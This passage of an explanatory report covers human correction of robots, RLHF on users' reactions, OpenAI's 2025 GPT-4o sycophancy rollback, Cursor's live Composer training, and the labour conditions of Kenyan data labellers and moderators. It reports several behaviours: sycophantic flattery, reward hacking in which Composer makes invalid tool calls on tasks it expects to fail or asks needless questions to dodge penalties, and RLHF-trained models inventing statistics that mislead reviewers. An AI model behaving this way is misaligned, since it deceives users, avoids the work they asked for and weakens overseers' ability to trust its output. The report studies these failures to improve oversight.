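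Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between computer-generated parked cars on a two-lane road. The program first copied 10,000 recorded expert actions, then went through five rounds of correction with up to 2,000 more actions in each. In the final tests, the copying program left the road six times and hit one obstacle. The DAgger program left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger program did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that these short tests are too limited to carry much statistical weight. HG-DAgger also did better in simulated tests.

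They also say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly spot danger and react. This problem grows as the robot improves, because the expert has to stay alert for rarer mistakes, much as Uber's safety drivers had to.

### Letting the robot ask

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help, so the person can do something else in the meantime. It asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, which it judges by whether five versions of its program, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. It also asks when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The second test is useful because a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as when fitting a ring over a peg.

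The user sets how often the robot may request help, such as on 1% of steps. The system sets its thresholds so that only the most unfamiliar 1% and the riskiest 1% of past situations would have triggered a request. After the person takes over, the robot resumes control when its own choice closely matches theirs and the estimated risk is low. A robot that hands over control when it is unsure behaves much like the one in the off-switch game.

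In a simulated task of putting a ring over a peg, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 tests, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for copying. HG-DAgger did slightly better at stacking blocks, with 56 successes to ThriftyDAgger's 52. When a real surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 tests, HG-DAgger in 10 and copying in none.

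The comparison between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger on the ring task isn't quite fair, because ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot asks for help but not how long the person then stays in control. Both methods had 10,000 steps of training. With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor stepped in 84 times and controlled the robot for 4,153 steps. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor stepped in 124 times but for only 1,705 steps. ThriftyDAgger had more than twice as many human-controlled steps to learn from, which may explain much of its advantage.

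Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of handovers, *L* is the cost of each switch of attention, measured in steps, and *I* is the average number of steps the person controls per handover. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if each switch cost the supervisor as much as about 61 steps of control. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is where HG-DAgger is most demanding.

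### The operator's workload

An experiment with ten people gives a better idea of the burden of watching robots. Hoque and colleagues asked each person to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task under four methods, in random order. Two of these, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, were earlier methods in which the robot also asks for help. When the robots could ask, participants played a memory card game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. Under HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots throughout, so they couldn't play.

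| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Times the person stepped in | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Seconds spent controlling a robot | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

HG-DAgger required the person's attention for the whole session, about 155 seconds per completed task. ThriftyDAgger required about 40 seconds of human control per completed task. Some of this difference is artificial, because displaying all three robots at once slowed the HG-DAgger sessions. Participants reported more mental effort and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. They found it hard to follow three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting them, often with requests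 about very similar situations.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, three robots of this quality kept one person busy for 58% of the session. The sessions lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, too short to show what happens over a full shift.

The controls also affect the workload. *DexDirect* (2026) compared ways of giving a robot demonstrations, which require control similar to that needed for corrections. Operators who guided the arm by hand reported an average workload of 2.01 on an adapted version of a standard questionnaire, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. They reported less mental effort and frustration even though they had to move the arm themselves. A supervisor in another building could not guide the arm by hand.

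Researchers often measure burden as the share of actions that the person performs. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses this measure but adds a workload questionnaire, which is sensible because the share of actions leaves out time spent watching. A robot that needs one correction an hour scores very well, but someone has to watch it for the whole hour if nobody knows when the correction will be needed.

### Combining correction with practice

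In the methods above, the robot learns only by imitating people, so it can't easily become better than they are. Reinforcement learning lets it try actions and learn which ones succeed, but on a real robot this can take too long and break things. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses human corrections to speed up reinforcement learning.

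For each task, an operator first gave examples of success and failure to train a program that recognises when the robot has succeeded, which usually took about five minutes. The operator then gave 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practised by itself while the operator watched and took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck or into trouble. The robot learned from these corrections and from its own attempts. In the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, the operator eventually stopped needing to intervene.

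The comparison was with imitation learning, mostly HG-DAgger, given a similar amount of human help. These are some of the results, each from 100 tests:

| Task | Hours of training | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Putting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 | 2% | 100% |

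HIL-SERL scored 100% on every task, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation, or about 54% counting only the tasks that used HG-DAgger. It also took less time, averaging 5.4 seconds instead of 9.6. The training hours include the robot's own attempts, resets and computing time as well as human control, but the operator had to be available to step in during all of that time.

A robot that passes 100 tests in a row may still fail sometimes. One that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 about once in 20 attempts. But the advantage over imitation is far too large to be chance. Both methods had similar human help, so the advantage must come mainly from how the robot used that help.

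Corrections helped more on some tasks than on others. Luo and colleagues also trained the robot with practice and 200 demonstrations but no corrections. Its success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but it still flipped an object in a pan every time. They considered live correction impractical for knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, so they used demonstrations instead.

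### Physical Intelligence's robots

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a much larger model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, the company added demonstrations, then let the robot practise while an expert watched some of the attempts and took over when needed.

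A second model learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing. The company used these predictions to label each action as good or bad, depending on how much it helped. The main model trained on all the actions and their labels, and when the robot was working, the company asked the model for good actions, so the robot could learn from its failures without copying them.

The tasks included making a double espresso within 200 seconds, folding a button-up shirt within 500, and assembling a cardboard box within 600. For the shirts and espresso, this training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and at least halved its failure rate. The company reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The gains came from both practice and corrections, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

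Amin and colleagues say that taking over from the robot is disruptive, that even experts vary in how well they do it, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would be unlikely to discover by itself.

### Getting more from fewer corrections

Several systems from 2026 are designed to use human help more efficiently. *BEE* (2026) is based on the observation that people's corrections are consistent in some directions and erratic in others. An operator might always lower the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways differently each time. BEE learns which parts of a correction are consistent and holds the robot more closely to those. Its success rate averaged 91.2% across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the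 same amount of practice data. It also needed the least human intervention on the real tasks.

This is lower than HIL-SERL's 100%, but the tasks and robots differ, so the two numbers don't show which method is better. Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, compares its method with both HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger.

Another approach is to have a machine make most of the corrections. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a separate model predicts when the robot's attempts are making no progress and returns it to a more promising position. This cut human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6% compared with the best earlier methods. As with Claude Code's auto mode, the person handles fewer problems but depends on the model to detect the rest.

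*RoboPrompt* (2026) aims to collect corrections while robots are at work. A person monitors the robot and occasionally steers it, and the system filters the steered attempts before using them for DAgger training. This could provide far more varied experience than a laboratory, but customers may be present when the robot makes the mistakes it is meant to learn from.

### What correction can't fix

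People can correct a robot only in the situations it reaches while they are there. If a problem comes up once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 practice attempts. Robots can also learn from practice in ways that go beyond the corrections. When Luo and colleagues forced a robot's gripper open partway through a task, the robot picked the part up again, which they attribute to its own exploration. But that robot still learned only from what happened in practice.

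Robots can also learn people's mistakes. According to *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, methods that treat every human correction as expert behaviour can teach robots to act hesitantly, inefficiently or wrongly. Humanoids are especially prone to this because their many joints make them hard to control remotely. ROVE's method therefore learns to estimate how useful each action was. Physical Intelligence estimated the usefulness of the robot's own actions in this way but labelled every human correction as good, which is reasonable only if its experts rarely make mistakes.

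If a driver using HG-DAgger takes over one second too late, the robot learns how to recover from a dangerous position, but the data don't show what it should have done in that second to avoid it. Keeping data from the whole attempt, as Physical Intelligence could, at least lets the system mark the robot's earlier actions as bad.

Taking control from a robot can itself introduce errors. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, found that when a person takes control of a robot hand, its fingers can jump because the person's hand is in a different position. They blended the person's commands with the robot's to smooth the change. Robots trained on the resulting corrections did 19% better on average than those trained on data from standard remote control.

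A program that trains only on its latest corrections may also get worse at what it could already do. DAgger reduces this risk by retraining on the data from every round. Physical Intelligence went back to its original general model each time and retrained it on all the data for the task, because this helped keep the model from drifting over several rounds. Both methods take more computing than training on the latest corrections alone, and neither guarantees that the robot will keep every old skill.

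Finally, someone has to know the right action. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate what would happen next, and few real tasks have such an expert. A human expert may also rely on things the robot can't sense, in which case the robot can't learn when to apply the correction. Reinforcement learning eases this requirement, because the operator only has to recognise success. Success is easy to recognise when the task is putting a cable in a clip, but much harder when the task is answering a question, because a user may approve of a chatbot's answer even when it is wrong.

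## ChatGPT and Cursor models retrained on users' reactions

Many questions have no simple test of success, so developers train chatbots on people's opinions of their answers. Those opinions traditionally came from paid raters. Some companies now also use ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep a piece of code, which cost very little to collect.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a chatbot already trained on a huge amount of text and on examples of good answers. People see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores each answer.

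The reward model turns scores into predictions with a logistic formula. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used it to train Meta's social chatbots. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference, *d*, is 1.5, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 82% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is only 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes the two scores closer together. A high score therefore means people would probably prefer the answer, not that the answer is true.

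Next, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't read most of these answers, so nobody notices if the reward model gets them wrong. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did for Meta's AI assistant. Training then maximises the average of

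score − *β* × ln(*q*/*p*)

where *q* is the new model's probability of giving the answer, *p* is the earlier model's, and *β* sets how much drifting costs.

The new model's behaviour depends heavily on *β*. If the earlier model was equally likely to give A or B, then with *β* at 1 the ideal new model gives A about 82% of the time and B 18%, matching people's preferences. With *β* at 0.1, it gives B about once for every three million times it gives A, although almost one person in five preferred B. Strong optimisation can thus turn a moderate preference for agreeable answers into near-constant agreement.

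The developer then repeats the process with new comparisons, because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it trained on. DAgger deals with a similar problem in robots. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to November 2024, correctly predicted 61.9% of people's choices in a batch from late December, where random guessing would get 50%. After Meta added the December data, accuracy rose to 74.2%.

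### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

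OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

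In an invented example of how this could happen, a frank answer scores 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and two changes each add 0.25 to the flattering answer's score. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they raise the flattering answer to 1.1, and training starts to push the model towards it. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it was a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. No test specifically measured sycophancy.

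OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, but later described that decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, two days of early use, including feedback from users, had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions had helped cause the fault, but testers and users who spoke up also helped expose it. They could describe how the model behaved in general, while a thumbs-up recorded only that someone liked an answer at that moment.

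OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to the opinions of staff who try the model, let volunteers test some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

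These changes are sensible, though it isn't obvious how much unease among testers should stop a release. A vague sense that something is off is weak evidence by itself, and some testers will dislike almost any change. OpenAI published no figures on how much more sycophantic the model had become, and no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it is impossible to say how much.

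### Giving users' reactions more weight

Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closer to isolating the effect of users' feedback. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the same chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

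In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Its helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and its safety scores fell with either weight. Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a reasonable compromise. They didn't measure sycophancy, but the experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible because it shows that training on users' reactions can change a chatbot's tone and make it perform worse in other ways.

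Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began adding repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since people rarely give hearts to refusals.

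The score can also mislead the developer. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot above the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In the live A/B test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely changed. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot may be exploiting errors in the reward model.

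### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, which runs on Composer, a model Cursor trains itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes training Composer on developers' reactions while they work. Daily Dose of DS, which dates the announcement to March 2026, gives as examples whether a developer keeps a suggested edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up message.

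Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of the current version. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it, then releases the new version if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour, so training is less likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor uses real people's reactions because people are much harder to simulate than a computer running code.

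Cursor reports these changes from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, published without a sample size or margin of error. The gains look small. If the 3.13% is a relative fall and 10% of users previously sent a complaint, about 9.7% would now. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but Cursor doesn't say how many cycles produced these. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Composer trains on, so they don't independently show that the code is better. For example, a subtle bug could stay in the code because nobody noticed it.

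Jackson and colleagues also report two reward hacks. In one, Composer exploited the way Cursor handled tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer was penalised for failing a task but not for making an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as examples of bad behaviour.

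The other hack involved clarifying questions, which are useful when an instruction is ambiguous. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more. Staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the editing rate would have fallen sharply.

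In both cases, the faults were in the rules Cursor used to turn what happened into rewards, and users did not have to be fooled into liking the behaviour. Staff had to find the faults because more data from users would have strengthened the same habits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users who need their work done will object. This is convincing for broken tool calls and unnecessary questions, which annoy people immediately. It is much less convincing for flattery, which people may enjoy, or for a security flaw that appears months later. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon to reflect such a flaw.

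Training in simulated sessions also requires staff to watch for unwanted behavior. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal when it had other tools. The team sometimes added rewards to correct such behavior, alongside existing ones for coding style and communication, but the model might learn to exploit each added reward too.

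### Answers that look right

Reviewers may also find a model's mistakes harder to catch after RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right.

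Judges approved more of the output after RLHF, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often judges accepted wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all output (percentage points) | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | Wrong output accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements on the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
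| Questions, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges' detection rate fell from 59% to about 35%. At the hypothetical checkpoint, review needed a 45% detection rate to be worth its cost when one action in 5,000 was harmful, so this drop would make it a waste of money.

The question-answering model got better at defending wrong answers. In one case it invented statistics that convinced a judge. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges typically tried. Judges made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

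Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding what looked right rather than from the training method.

The models had about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was small even in 2024, and the judges worked under tight time limits. The programming reward only simulated human checking, although its ratings matched the judges' almost as well as the judges' matched each other's. The experiment shows that the effect can arise from ordinary training, but the percentages may be quite different for current models or for reviewers with more time.

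### Why people reward agreement

People may also reward a bad answer because they like what it says about them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

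Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, people talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
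| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The percentages compare the average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of people who received sycophantic replies and people who received non-sycophantic ones. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments recorded what people said they would do soon afterwards, not what they did, and nobody could check who was right in the real conflicts. Still, the experiments assigned people to the replies at random, so the sycophancy caused the higher ratings. Some of the harm may fall on the other person in the dispute, who doesn't get an apology and never had a chance to rate the chatbot.

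Ratings from actual use also suggest this, though less conclusively. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". Examples include a chatbot confirming that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, or writing every message in someone's romantic life. Even the most common severe cases, those with a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

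In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. They may have valued the help while disliking the part that worried the researchers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but relying on that reward model alone would not have reduced the problem.

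### Tired approvals as training data

Approval fatigue could also distort the data that developers use to train agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a cycle in which a tired person accepts any plan that sounds fluent, and training on that approval makes the agent produce more such plans. Confident summaries and simplified plans are easier to skim, so the next reviewer checks even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval regardless of how carefully the person reviewed the plan.

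Evidence exists for separate parts of this cycle. Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the planted dangerous commands late in a session than early on, though they missed most of them even early, so fatigue may be only part of the problem. Wen and colleagues showed that training on imperfect judgements can make errors harder to detect, but their judges weren't answering a long run of permission prompts. Nobody has shown that a commercial agent became harder to supervise because its developer trained it on approvals from tired users.

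Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of the same agent, one on approvals from early in people's sessions and one on approvals from late in them, with similar tasks in both sets. New reviewers, who didn't know which copy they were supervising, would then look for planted errors and for the agent's own mistakes. If they missed more of the second copy's mistakes, and the two copies' mistakes were equally serious, that would support the hypothesis. If they caught the same share from both, fatigue probably matters less than Mitchell and colleagues fear. Adding a third copy, trained only on approvals that independent experts had confirmed, would show how much harm careless approvals cause in general.

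Companies could look for early signs without retraining anything. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of tiredness. This pattern would be some evidence, but users also tend to tire during long tasks, and those tasks might need different kinds of summary anyway. Comparing successive versions of an agent on the same tasks would avoid this problem.

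### The case for repeated feedback

Despite these failures, repeated feedback can make a model much better at things people can judge. At Meta, annotators talked to user-created characters while viewing each character's instructions, and marked replies that broke them. Between the second and eighth versions of the model, the share of replies that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, as measured by an AI judge. In a broader set of conversations, the share fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

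Some problems would have been hard to fix without real conversations. Meta's chatbot often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. After Meta collected examples and corrected the reward model's bias towards English, the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. The rate of unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, although it had risen in some middle versions. With only one round of training, the chatbot could have kept making those refusals.

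Seven of the eight versions released to the public also increased engagement in A/B tests. That was Meta's goal, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without benefiting from it. By the seventh version, the chatbot's score on a hard mathematics test had also fallen to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the model it came from.

Feedback seems to work best when users can recognise a fault and have no reason to like it. A user who writes in Hindi knows at once that an English reply is wrong, but one who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may not know what a good answer looks like and may strongly prefer a particular one.

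### Better signals

One remedy is to wait and see how things turn out. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and Cursor expects to learn from longer tasks, where people judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. The ratings Sharma and colleagues studied show that waiting helps only if people discover the mistake. Ratings were well below average when a conversation contained signs that a user had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often with regret. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average.

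Return visits are an even weaker measure of long-term benefit. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But Cheng's participants were also more willing to return to the sycophantic AI, so rewarding return visits could make sycophancy worse.

Written principles can tell raters and developers what to reward when users prefer the wrong behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. That principle didn't prevent the problem because no release test measured whether the model followed it.

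Audits before release can fill that gap, but they take time. The GPT-4o problem became clear only after two days of public use, long enough for Composer to go through nine complete cycles. A company that updates a model every five hours can run automatic tests each time, but its staff can't spend days talking to every version. They could instead examine a version every week or so and compare it with one from a month earlier, which would also reveal changes too gradual to notice from one cycle to the next.

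Companies can also rely more on trained raters. Meta made raters' comparisons the main reward for its social chatbots because users' reactions were too noisy. It also predicted whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples. Han and colleagues object that trained raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users want. This objection is fair for tone or humour, but users' wishes are a poor guide to whether a medical answer is correct.

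Training alone doesn't make raters reliable, either. Wen and colleagues chose experienced people and paid them more for correct judgements, yet RLHF still made wrong answers more convincing to them. Experts without a time limit would give better feedback, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale model training.

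## People paid to rate and monitor AI

Companies pay people to rate and label much of the data that chatbots learn from, and some of this work is distressing. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company whose staff in Kenya, Uganda and India label data for technology firms. Workers in Kenya read and categorized passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech.

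OpenAI used the workers' labels to train a separate program that detects harmful text, and built it into ChatGPT to stop such text from reaching users. This labeling differed from the work of raters in RLHF, who choose between two chatbot answers.

### Labelling text for OpenAI

For the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers and examined payslips and internal documents. Sama and OpenAI disputed parts of the workers' account.

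| | Workers and documents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70, according to Sama |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time, according to Sama |
| Limits | One worker described reading such passages "all through the week" | OpenAI had understood that exposure would have a limit and that workers could opt out without penalty |

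A worker who labels 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70 a shift. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and most people take about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a worker labeling 250 a shift would have little time to think about a label or recover from the last passage. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

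OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and the staff who checked the labels. Even so, doubling the lowest take-home rate would have raised the price by only about 11%, ignoring tax, or roughly $21,000 on contracts worth $200,000.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said it quit because OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories in a separate pilot project, and Sama's East African staff had objected. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Workers told Perrigo that their managers had instead cited bad publicity from a TIME story about Sama's work for Facebook.

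Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit content. Others lost their jobs. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, so the bonus made up 29% of their pay before commission. When managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such material, the workers replied that "it was a way to provide for our families."

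### The Facebook moderators' case

Sama also employed content moderators in Nairobi, who decided whether Facebook posts broke the platform's rules. Labellers do a different job, producing examples for a program to learn from. Moderators' injuries are therefore not direct evidence of how training AI affects people, but both jobs can involve hours of disturbing material.

In 2022, Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued over working conditions. In a second case, begun in 2023, about 185 moderators are suing Meta and the contractors Sama and Majorel. They say they received about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in Europe and the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), the plaintiffs want $1.6 billion in compensation. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited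 mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained practitioners on site.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from medical diagnoses. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 Facebook content moderators in Kenya with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The moderators' lawyers filed his findings in court on 4 December 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, a brief second-hand account, reports that 81% had severe PTSD symptoms.

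The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* gives the number examined as 140, so nearly everyone Kanyanya saw seems to have received a diagnosis. The job may harm almost everyone who does it, or the people who were ill may have been the ones who joined the lawsuit and came forward for an examination. They had also lost their jobs, which could have made their symptoms worse. If, hypothetically, 1,000 people had done this work over the years and nobody outside the group was ill, the rate would be 14% instead of nearly 100%, but 140 people from one company's operation would still have serious illnesses.

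The court has not yet ruled on whether Meta or its contractors are responsible. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026. In April the court ordered a Meta director to be cross-examined about a written statement. allAfrica presented the order as a victory for the moderators, but it seems to be only a procedural step. The case returned to court on 19 October with the claims still unproven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

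The delay matters because some moderators are waiting for treatment. In 2023 a Kenyan court ordered the companies to provide proper medical and psychological care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023). In April 2026 one moderator said that the moderators had still received no mental health care and that most were getting worse.

A change in Kenyan law could also make it harder to hold companies like Meta responsible. In August 2026 parliament approved amendments that make outsourcing firms answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) says this effectively frees the company that hires them from legal responsibility. That company often decides what material workers see and how much it will pay, and without that responsibility it would have less reason to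 pay for shorter shifts or better care.

### A newer case about training AI

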